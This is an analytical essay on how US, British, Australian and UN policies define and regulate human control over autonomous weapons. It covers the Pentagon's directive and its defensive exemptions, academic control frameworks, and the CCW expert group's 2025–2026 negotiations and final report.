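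American officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement of June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not use that phrase, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further intervention by an operator. As Lawfare explains, the directive neither bans nor permits any particular type of weapon. It mainly determines which weapons need extra scrutiny before the military develops them.

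The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. These limits are set in advance, but the directive doesn't specify how large the area or how long the time may be.

The extra scrutiny is a *senior review*, held once before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, two under secretaries of defence and the second most senior US officer must all approve the weapon. Before development, they check that its design allows enough human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that there are plans for realistic tests. Before fielding, they need test results, trained operators, a full legal review and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

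Whether a weapon needs this review depends largely on who selects the target. Weapons that attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" selected by an operator are *semi-autonomous* and do not need it. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone that completes an attack on a tank its pilot has marked is exempt. A weapon like Harpy, which searches for any radar that matches its library, would need a review if the United States developed it.

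The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but a separate part of the directive still requires a legal review of the weapon.

It is hard to tell how much difference the senior review makes. Breaking Defense reports a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed one. A Pentagon spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

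### The exemption for supervised defence

Certain defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, are exempt from the senior review. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the weapon and it selects only materiel targets. The weapon must also provide local defence "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" and protect an installation or platform with people in it.

Supervision reduces the risk that a weapon goes on firing after a mistake. The directive requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which does not necessarily mean before the first shot. That standard is realistic for a gun that has a second or two to act. But the requirement applies to the weapon's design, and the operator may still not realise that anything is wrong. On USS Gettysburg, nobody ordered a halt for almost five minutes.

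The restriction to materiel targets keeps the weapon from selecting people. A soldier can stop being a lawful target in a moment by surrendering or being wounded, and a sensor may not detect the change. A missile can't lose its status as a target in this way. But the directive doesn't require the object to be unoccupied, so a fighter jet with a pilot in it also counts as materiel. The restriction would not have protected the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

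Local defence limits what the weapon is likely to encounter and keeps it close to something its operators know well. The 2023 text loosens this condition by allowing "networked defense", in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the installation it protects. A network can give an isolated crew information it lacks, which the Patriot battery in Kuwait needed, but a weapon that defends a distant base may fire over roads and air routes that its operators can't see.

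The exemption covers only time-critical or saturation attacks, in which waiting for human approval would be dangerous. It does not specify how short the time for approval must be, so an attack by a hundred slow drones might count as a saturation attack even if an officer had time to approve shots at 25 of them.

The last condition, that there are people to protect, explains why a government might accept a higher risk of error, since those people may die if the defenders wait. However, the directive has a separate exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where defenders who wait may lose only equipment. This exemption requires supervision and materiel targets, but neither its text nor the flow chart at the back of the directive mentions local defence, interception or a time-critical attack.

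Suppose an uncrewed American boat detects an Iranian patrol boat with ten people aboard, approaching slowly from 8 kilometres away. An officer ashore has several minutes to decide how to respond. If designers intended the weapon to defend the boat, it could be exempt from senior review even if it could open fire without the officer's approval. The law of attack would still apply, as would the duty to allow appropriate human judgement. But the strongest reason for the first exemption, protecting a crew who could die within seconds, is missing because the boat has no crew and the officer has time to decide.

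Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and trained operators. Commanders also need specific approval to use them outside the terms of the exemption. A ship's gun, for example, loses its exemption if someone mounts it on a lorry and uses it to find and attack vehicles.

### The 2023 revision and the order of 2026

The 2023 text was the first major update to the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original. A former official whose office rewrote the policy recalls in *War on the Rocks* that people had misread the 2012 version. Campaigners thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons.

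| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may intervene after activation | A "human operator" | An "operator" |
| What an exempt supervised weapon may select | Any target except people | Materiel targets |
| What it may defend | Crewed sites, and crewed platforms from on board | Also sites and platforms through a network, and uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Help for officials | Text only | Flow chart and a working group |

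The omission of the word "human" does not change the meaning, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. The wider exemptions matter more. Most of the other additions are procedural. Breaking Defense reports that the policy grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI but no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account, describes the core as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical, and for that reason called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

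On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. The memorandum gives few clues about what a new directive would contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't mention the senior review or its exemptions.

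Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 policy, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents with systems the military had fielded in a hurry.

The order also followed a dispute over who sets the limits. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, so it can easily adapt or weaken the rules.

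CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The directive covers autonomous systems only if they are weapon systems, so software that only recommends buildings to bomb could fall outside it. A wider definition could cover software such as Maven, whose recommendations matter even though a person approves each strike.

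### British and Australian policy

Britain has made a stronger promise than the United States, but until recently it used a much narrower definition of "autonomous". In 2018 it told the UN talks that its weapons would always operate under human control "as an absolute guarantee of human oversight". Its 2017 military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which neither Phalanx nor Harpy does. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, notes that a House of Lords committee called this definition "out of step" with those used elsewhere. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence moved closer to the American approach by ruling out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels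 of human judgment".

Australia describes control as something the whole organisation exercises. In 2019 it presented the UN talks with a "system of control" that starts with a weapon's design and legal review, continues through training and rules of engagement, and ends with an evaluation after use. This resembles Ekelhof's account of targeting as control distributed among many people. Both have the same weakness, because a long list of safeguards does not determine whether anyone must approve a particular attack.

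### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted more definite rules. They wrote their report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour limits on autonomous weapons, and later helped write the proposal to extend meaningful human control to decision-support systems.

They reject the view, which they attribute to the Netherlands, that commanders exercise enough control just by planning an attack. They think planning gives too little control over targets that turn up later, especially among civilians. But they also reject a single strict rule for all weapons, because it would hamper defences against rockets and missiles. They propose a strict default that states could relax only through internationally agreed exceptions.

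The report uses five levels of control, slightly adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human part.

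Levels 1 and 2 are the default. Each exception is an if-then rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is doing, where it is and how it works, and the "then" part gives the required level of control.

Level 3 could be enough for a planned strike on known military objects, because people have already made the real targeting decisions. It could also be enough for targets found during a mission, if the setting is simple enough and a person confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 could be enough for defending sites or vehicles with people in them. The report's examples are Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and the German MANTIS gun. Level 5 is never acceptable. Loitering, swarming or learned decision-making are reasons for more human control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

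The great strength of this scheme is that a person chooses the target by default, so whoever wants less control must first get agreement on an exception. Under the American directive, by contrast, three senior officials can approve a weapon for almost any purpose, even if it doesn't qualify for an exemption.

But Sharkey's levels are based on a person's formal powers and leave out the time available to use them. A reviewer who picks a name from a list every 20 seconds therefore ranks above a captain who supervises a ship's gun such as Phalanx. When a missile is two seconds away, nobody can veto the gun's first burst, so in practice the gun is at level 5, which the report forbids even though it accepts Phalanx. People control the gun at that point through choices they made earlier, which the scale does not measure.

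The ban on level 5 also rules out some uses that seem defensible, such as a ten-minute search for a military convoy on an almost empty mountain road after jamming has cut the data link. Supporters of the ban could reply that armies would soon call any road almost empty. Whether this fair worry justifies the ban depends on how far one trusts commanders to judge such conditions honestly.

### Rockets at a base, and a vehicle in a town

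Suppose militants fire 20 rockets at an army base from 12 kilometres away. At an average of 300 metres a second, the rockets arrive in 40 seconds. The base's radar takes 5 seconds to track them and predict where they will land, and the interceptors must launch 15 seconds before impact. That leaves an officer 20 seconds to decide, or one second for each rocket.

The officer cannot approve each shot, but could approve the defence as a whole by confirming that no friendly helicopters are nearby and allowing the system to engage everything that will land inside the fence. If the rockets come from 6 kilometres away, there is no time even for that, so the officer must switch the system to automatic beforehand.

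This use meets every condition of the American exemption and qualifies for level 4 under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules. Few harmless objects follow a rocket's arc towards the base, so the main remaining danger is debris falling on houses outside the base. The system can reduce this danger by ignoring rockets that will land on empty ground.

Suppose the base also has a gun that automatically fires back at the place the rockets came from. The gun might prevent another salvo, but it doesn't intercept rockets, and the launcher may be in a school playground. The gun falls outside the American exemption, so it would need a senior review. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception covers weapons that defend "human-occupied sites", so on a literal reading it might permit the gun at level 4. Permitting it would be a mistake, because the officer can probably spend a minute checking the launch site between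 salvos, and should do so before anyone fires back.

The second use is defending an armoured vehicle with a crew of three as it drives through a town. The vehicle carries a launcher that shoots down anti-tank rockets and a machine gun that can turn towards the source of a shot. A rocket fired from 100 metres at 250 metres a second takes 0.4 seconds to arrive. That is too short for anyone to approve or veto the interception, so the crew have to decide before they enter the street whether to turn the system on. They have to weigh the risk of fragments from the explosion injuring pedestrians against the risk of a rocket killing the crew if the system is off.

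The machine gun, by contrast, would aim at a person in a window, who may be a gunman or a resident who has come to look. The crew's armour protects them from rifle fire, so they can usually take a few seconds to check, or drive away.

| | Fires at | Time for a person | American exemption | Level under the exception for defence | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base's interceptors | Rockets in flight | 0 to 20 seconds for the salvo | Yes | 4 | Automatic fire within preset limits |
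| Base's return fire | The launch site | Perhaps a minute | No | 4, read literally | A person approves |
| Vehicle's interceptor | A rocket in flight | Less than half a second | Yes | 4 | The crew switch it on street by street |
| Vehicle's machine gun | A person in a window | A few seconds | No | 4, read literally | A person selects the target |

In the town, the "where" part of an if-then rule should require more human control over the gun. It can't require more control over the interceptor, because there is no time for a person to exercise it. A rule that sets one level of control for the whole vehicle would therefore be wrong for one of its two weapons.

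### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the operator

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, starts from practical measures and divides them into three groups. People can limit the weapon itself, including its types of target and where and how long it operates. They can control the environment, for instance by using barriers or warnings to keep civilians out. They can also control the weapon through human-machine interaction, which includes supervision and the ability to step in.

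A simple formula shows how the three fit together. Suppose a weapon encounters *N* civilian objects that it could mistake for targets, misclassifies each with probability *p*, and has an operator who catches a share *c* of its mistakes. The expected number of wrong attacks is

*Np*(1 − *c*)

Clearing the area lowers *N*, a tighter target profile lowers *p*, and better supervision raises *c*. With 50 similar objects, a 1 per cent error rate and an operator who catches half the errors, the expected number of uncaught errors is 0.25. Reducing the number of similar objects to two cuts it to 0.01.

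When a rocket is half a second away, *c* is zero, so people can reduce mistakes only through the other two factors. At the base, they can close the airspace to helicopters and set the system to ignore anything that does not fly like a rocket. A patrol in a town has much less control over who is nearby, which is why it needs a person to control the machine gun. Lowering *p* may also lower *c*, because, as Hawley found with Patriot, operators of a system that seldom errs become worse at noticing when it does.

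This scheme covers controls exercised before and during an attack, so it describes Phalanx better than Sharkey's scale does. But it doesn't specify how much control is enough, so a commander could adopt one measure from each group and still have far too little control over a weapon.

### Devitt's advance control directive

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, a military version of the directives in which patients who expect to lose the ability to make decisions record which treatments they would accept. Before a mission, people with the proper authority would consult experts and specify what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for human control. The directive would also cover systems that act too slowly for people to keep paying attention, such as an underwater vehicle that spends weeks crossing an ocean.

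Before the document is signed, commanders would work with the system in development, exercises and simulations. Engineers would slow down a fast engagement so that people could examine each decision in it, and speed up a long patrol so that people could see how the system behaves over weeks. Devitt argues that people have to do this careful thinking beforehand because it does not get faster under pressure. If something goes wrong, investigators can compare what the system did with what the commanders authorised.

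Slow-motion rehearsals could improve on current practice by showing officers how their Aegis doctrine statements interact, which the officers Montgomery interviewed did not fully understand. A rehearsal of the Vincennes's standing orders might have shown that they left an airliner almost no way to appear harmless.

The comparison with medicine is limited because patients consent to risks to themselves, while a commander would be accepting risks on behalf of civilians who have no say. Patients may also not foresee what will happen when they write a medical directive, which is why many appoint someone to interpret their wishes. A military directive would also need a named person who can suspend it when conditions change.

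A patient's directive normally takes effect only when the patient can't decide, a useful restriction that Devitt does not develop for military use. If military directives applied only when nobody had time to decide, they would cover the vehicle's interceptor but usually not the machine gun. Devitt describes a method and leaves the limits to others, so the quality of each directive would depend on who writes and checks it.

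### Stretching the word "defensive"

A commander might park an armed robot 300 metres from a suspected enemy position and wait for someone to shoot at it. The robot fires back each time. Every shot is defensive in a narrow sense, but the commander sent the robot there to find and kill enemy fighters. This may be lawful, since the fighters are lawful targets. But the robot operates under loose controls that make sense for a ship's crew with only seconds to stop an attack, and using them here puts residents at risk if the position is in a block of flats.

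Defence and attack were already hard to separate in 1988. The USS Vincennes fired in self-defence at what its captain took to be an attacking fighter, but the cruiser had entered Iranian waters while fighting gunboats.

The American directive deals well with this problem for crewed vehicles and bases, because its exemption covers only weapons that intercept an attack. A commander whose system can only shoot down rockets gains little by provoking fire. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to interception. If the robot fires only at materiel targets, such as gun trucks, and an officer supervises it, the Pentagon could class it as defensive and skip the senior review. Outsiders would probably never learn of the decision, because the Pentagon doesn't discuss individual weapons.

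Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception has the opposite weakness. It excludes the robot because nobody is inside, but it would cover a crewed armoured vehicle, which a commander could send to the same spot. Combining the two texts would close most of the gap, because a weapon would then need to protect people and do nothing except intercept.

The SIPRI and ICRC scheme is harder to abuse in this way because it does not depend on the word "defensive". Moving the robot forward changes what it may encounter, so its users have to reconsider its targets, area and supervision. But they judge for themselves whether the new limits are strict enough. An advance control directive could lapse automatically when the robot leaves a stated area, but the commander who wants to provoke fire may also be the one who sets that area. The directive would still give investigators evidence of the plan.

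An enemy who knows what triggers an automatic defence could also provoke it into firing at the wrong thing, a danger similar to the one Gallego described. A weapon that only intercepts objects on course for its own base gives the enemy fewer ways to do this than one that fires back at launch sites.

A ban on moving defensive weapons forward would go too far, because soldiers advancing towards an enemy need to stop incoming rockets as much as soldiers in a camp do. A commander's motive for moving the weapons is also hard to prove. It is easier to check what the weapons can fire at. A rule could let them fire without human approval only at munitions already heading for people, and require a human decision before they fire at a launcher, gunman or vehicle.

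Under such a rule, a munition circling near a radar that is guiding missiles towards aircraft could not attack the radar without approval, even if the aircrews had only seconds before the missiles reached them. States could add an exception for radars that are guiding missiles in flight, but they would have to define it narrowly, or commanders could stretch it to cover any radar that might guide missiles later.

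## The United Nations talks on context-appropriate control, 2025 to 2026

Governments have tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group was to set out what an agreement might contain, leaving open whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. By May 2025 it contained the phrase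 "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegations disagreed about what the phrase required and whether it belonged in the text.

### Three questions in May 2025

At an online meeting on 28 May, in den Bosch asked three questions. The first was whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. The second was whether people can sometimes exercise control less directly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The third was which features of the context should determine how much control people must exercise, and when.

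According to Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, Germany, France, Australia and Brazil said that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France wanted people to exercise it when they program the system and when they set its mission, with limits on time, space and objectives. France added that some situations call for more direct control, such as the ability to switch the weapon off where feasible. Austria disagreed, saying that control is always necessary, during the engagement as well as during development.

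Ireland gave the fullest answer to the third question. It said a weapon on the open sea, with few civilians about, might need less direct control than one in a town. People need to use more judgement if the target is hard to distinguish from civilians, or if it might be a soldier who has surrendered. Ireland also considered how well the technology can tell targets apart and how predictably it behaves. These factors explain most of the difference between a frigate's gun and a munition searching for lorries in a town. The Interagency Institute, an observer, raised the remaining factor, time, and warned that control means little once operations move faster than people can follow.

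The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase itself. Russia called it subjective and said it had no general relation to international law. The United States argued that IHL contains no such requirement and that states already understood "human control" in different ways. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures to fulfil them.

Australia and Britain agreed that control is not a separate legal requirement, but supported the phrase because people need control to obey the law. The campaign group Article 36 defended the phrase as shorthand for more specific obligations elsewhere in the text.

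The American objection has some merit, since an officer with 13 seconds to respond to a missile gets no guidance from the term "context-appropriate". But the Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate" levels of human judgement, which is just as vague. The disagreement was also narrower than it sounded, because Russia listed limits on target types, duration, area and scale as acceptable forms of control, much as France did. Russia differed mainly in wanting each state to choose its own methods, which would leave other states no standard for criticising the choice.

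Several delegations wanted to separate judgement from control. Pakistan told the group that September that judgement means answering the legal questions, such as whether the target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting, changing or stopping the attack. A person can have one without the other. The F-16 pilot who bombed a compound through cloud could have held back the bomb but could not see whether a family had moved in. An officer who recognises a friendly jet one second before the ship's gun hits it knows the attack should stop but has too little time to stop it.

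### Is a stop switch enough?

Human Rights Watch told the May meeting that humans must exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because whoever uses the weapon must weigh civilian harm against military advantage as they stand at that moment. It said it did not demand absolute human control.

The first is that a stop switch is useful only if the operator has time to use it. This is plainly true for a single shot, as the late order to hold fire on USS Gettysburg showed.

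An off switch is more useful on a weapon that attacks repeatedly. Suppose a weapon has ten targets and fires at one every 30 seconds. The operator needs 70 seconds from the first shot to realise that it is hitting civilian lorries and press the switch. By then it has fired three times, at 0, 30 and 60 seconds, so the switch saves the other seven lorries.

Designers can often make the switch more useful by adding a delay. If the weapon shows the operator each target it has chosen and waits 20 seconds before it fires, an operator who needs 5 seconds to spot an obvious error can save the first lorry too. The delay matters very little against a parked vehicle, but a ship that waited 20 seconds to fire at a missile travelling at 900 metres a second would be lost. A government that offers a stop switch as its safeguard should therefore have to state how long the operator gets to use it, and why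 that time could not be longer. The switch also needs a working data link, which an enemy may jam.

The phrase "at the time of attack" is imprecise. A captain who turns on a ship's gun for ten minutes as missiles approach has arguably made a decision at the time of attack, although the gun picks each target. In the earlier model of civilians arriving at a target, the chance that someone has turned up is about 4 per cent after ten minutes, compared with 78 per cent after six hours. If Human Rights Watch would accept a ten-minute-old judgement in a quiet place, its position is closer to Germany's than it appears from the speeches. If it wants a separate judgement about each object, it has to explain how the captain should defend the ship.

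### Which comes first, control or context?

Its second point is that Ireland would start with the context and work out how much control it requires, while Human Rights Watch would start with how much control people can really exercise and ask which contexts are acceptable.

The two methods often give the same answer when applied honestly. For example, Ireland and Human Rights Watch would both oppose using a munition that searches for lorries and has no data link in a town. Ireland would say that a person must approve each attack in a town, which this munition does not allow. Human Rights Watch would say that people have too little control over the munition to use it there.

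Because time pressure is part of the context, a commander who wants to hit a convoy before it disperses could argue that less control is "appropriate" for that attack. In Human Rights Watch's view, the lack of time is a reason to call off the attack. That seems right when the attacker chose when to strike.

The principle works badly for people who cannot choose the context in which they use a weapon. If ballistic missiles are falling on a city, the defenders have seconds to respond and must fight where they are. Taken literally, the principle would require them to leave their interceptors off. They can improve the context a little, for instance by closing the airspace to airliners, but after that they have only as much control as the remaining time allows. The principle therefore suits planned strikes and searches for targets much better than defence against an attack under way.

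Human Rights Watch also doubts that weapons stay in the contexts for which governments justify them. Supporters of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, often said that armies could use them safely against tanks in a desert. Armies then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. This is good evidence that a promise about where a weapon will be used is worth little by itself, but weaker evidence about weapons that can fire only at a narrow kind of object. The US Army later put Phalanx guns on land to protect bases in Iraq, where far more people lived nearby than on the open sea, but the guns still fired at incoming rockets and mortar shells. A munition that recognises vehicles by their shape is much easier to misuse, because it will work just as well on a street as in a desert.

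### The measures in the December 2025 text

By 18 December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on a full draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" for autonomous weapons to comply with international law, and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it. Nearly all these measures were limits set in advance, and the draft did not require a person to approve each attack.

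The main measure was to restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself. Another was to make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The table applies these measures to two cases from earlier sections.

| Measure | Ship's gun on the open sea | Search for a convoy on an empty mountain road | Main weakness |
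|---|---|---|---|
| Types of targets | Fast, low, inbound objects | Military lorries close together | A friendly jet or a civilian lorry may fit the profile |
| Duration | While missiles threaten the ship | Ten minutes from the last sighting | The draft gives no maximum |
| Area | About 2 kilometres around the ship | The stretch of road the convoy could have reached | A small area can still be crowded |
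| Number of engagements | As many as there are missiles | No more than the lorries in the convoy | Too low a number could leave a ship defenceless |
| Deactivation | The crew's "hold fire" control | A signal from the operator, or self-destruction when time runs out | The signal may come too late or not arrive |

The draft set no numerical limits, and probably could not have, because a ten-minute limit that is generous on an empty road would be reckless on a busy one. Commanders therefore had to judge what was strict enough.

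Unlike the other limits, a cap on the number of engagements protects mainly against systematic errors, which are also the ones that a few successful tests are most likely to miss. In the earlier extreme case, the software gets all 50 civilian lookalikes right or all 50 wrong. If an army has enough munitions in the air to hit them all, a cap of four reduces the worst outcome from 50 wrong attacks to four, and the average from 0.5 to 0.04. If the errors are independent, the cap makes almost no difference, because more than four in one search would be very rare. Unlike a stop switch, the cap works even if nobody notices that anything is wrong.

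The "and/or" in the deactivation measure was a real concession, because a munition with no data link could satisfy the measure by destroying itself after two hours. This would prevent the weapon from searching indefinitely, but nobody could call it back if a bus appeared in the tenth minute.

Under the draft, a system should not significantly alter its own mission parameters, for instance through machine learning in the field, without human intervention. The draft prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. States were also to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects.

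The December version had put "identify" back into the description of an autonomous weapon, according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. In May, Austria had said that if a weapon had to identify its target as well as select and engage it, only one of five loitering munitions in the chair's background paper would count. The Americans, by contrast, thought that loitering munitions and ships' guns generally do identify their targets, and that the word would mostly exclude simple contact mines. If "identify" means matching a signal against a stored profile, the American reading is more natural. But a government that wants to keep a weapon outside the rules could adopt the Austrian reading.

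### What the ICRC and Human Rights Watch wanted to add

In January 2026, Human Rights Watch criticised the draft's prohibitions for mostly repeating existing law in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). It asked for explicit bans on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and on systems that target people. It would have accepted "context-appropriate" in place of "meaningful".

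The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) also called for a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces and armed groups would get these weapons.

The ban would still allow most self-defence, because interceptors fire at missiles and rockets. It would prohibit an armoured vehicle's gun that automatically fires at a figure in a window. Like the American restriction to materiel targets, it would not protect the crew of a jet that a computer misidentifies as a missile.

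The ICRC also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops and stops being one when they get off, whereas a tank's status seldom changes. The December draft had contained such a restriction, but the chair's draft of July 2026 did not.

This rule would allow Harpy to search for air defence radars but not for commercial lorries that might be carrying ammunition. An army could still attack such lorries if a person picked each one, even if its enemy responded to the rule by moving everything in them. The rule would restrict the army most where jamming makes it impossible for a person to pick each lorry, and there the risk of hitting the wrong one is also high.

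### The report of 4 September 2026

By the time the group's last session began on 31 August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research. The chair circulated a revised version on 3 September. A United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records Switzerland calling the revision the minimum basis for moving forward and warning against further deletions. Delegations still made more deletions before adopting the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus the next evening.

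The report covers lethal autonomous weapon systems, which paragraph 25 describes as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Such a system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph in the EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

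Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood this paragraph, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. Whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. On this reading, a ship's gun built to stop missiles is covered because it could also shoot down a piloted jet, so governments cannot exclude a weapon by calling it defensive. Being covered does not make a weapon unlawful, since paragraph 25 only determines which weapons the rest of the text is about.

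The description does not cover a weapon if people have specified its target. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it chooses among them, the description applies. It therefore covers some uses of a loitering munition and not others.

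Sari worries more about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be functionally integrated, which would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair thought the new wording meant much the same. Sari doubts this because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a separate computer may check it and any of several weapons may fire, with the combination changing from hour to hour. If the wording is read literally, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can send data to one. States could then have to review a great deal of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. The wording might also cover some targeting software that the rules would otherwise miss, at least where no person comes between the software and the weapon.

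The phrase the group had long debated ended up weaker. In September, Human Rights Watch had urged states in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". But when in den Bosch presented the adopted report the following week, he described a requirement of "control and human judgement", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript. He also left out "context-appropriate".

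*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* ("AI weapons with a lower threshold of 'human control': a disaster in the making?", 2026), in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, reports that the United States was among those that wanted this order of words. Portugal and Pakistan resisted it, fearing that "control" alone could mean control by a machine. The change would matter little to a captain who judges the situation, sets the limits and then turns on a gun, but it could matter a good deal if an army argued that an automatic geographic limit was all the control a weapon needed.

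### Türkiye's reading of self-protection

On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye stated the terms on which it would join the consensus. It understood that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also understood that references to control do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The chair agreed to put the statement on the record.

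One delegation's reading does not bind other states, but this one fits what Germany, France and Australia had said in 2025. A text that ruled out this reading would have banned automatic missile defence, and states whose navies depend on it would have blocked the text.

The problem is that "self-protection" is a broad term. It covers an armoured vehicle's rocket interceptor, but it could equally cover its machine gun, or a robot that a commander parks near an enemy position to draw fire. Türkiye did not limit its statement to intercepting incoming munitions, or to cases in which nobody has time to decide.

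### What states removed

The magazine 한겨레21 compared the final report with the chair's draft of June 2026 and found that several safeguards had been removed. The table lists the main ones, with any objections recorded in the magazine or the UN transcripts.

| Safeguard in the June draft | Main reason given for removing it |
|---|---|
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires | Israel: the law requires only a reasonable assessment of expected harm. United States: another paragraph already covers this |
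| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The chair: "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties |
| Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Russia, India and Israel: terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" are unclear |
| A limit on the number of autonomous engagements | None recorded |
| No material change to targets or mission parameters without a person | None recorded |
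| A legal review of changes that affect how a weapon selects and engages targets | None recorded |

It is unclear what happened to the rule on mission parameters. Türkiye's remark about paragraph 36(d) suggests that some version of the rule was still in the text a few hours before adoption, so delegations either deleted it that evening or kept it in a weaker form. The limits on target types, duration and area seem to have survived, since the magazine does not list them among the deletions.

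Losing the rule on anticipating effects is probably the most serious change, because control in advance works only if people can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. The two objections to the rule also conflict, since the Americans said it merely repeated existing law and Israel said it demanded more than the law does. Israel is right that surprises are common in war and that the law judges commanders on the information they had. But the rule was limited to what IHL requires "in the circumstances", and a commander who has no idea what a weapon will hit can hardly assess the expected harm. Austria pointed out that the rule had long been in the text unchallenged.

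The argument over predictability was partly about how much to expect. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as the ability to record, keep and reconstruct what a system received, produced and did. This is a modest demand, and the Vincennes case shows its value, since without such records investigators would have had little except the crew's mistaken memories.

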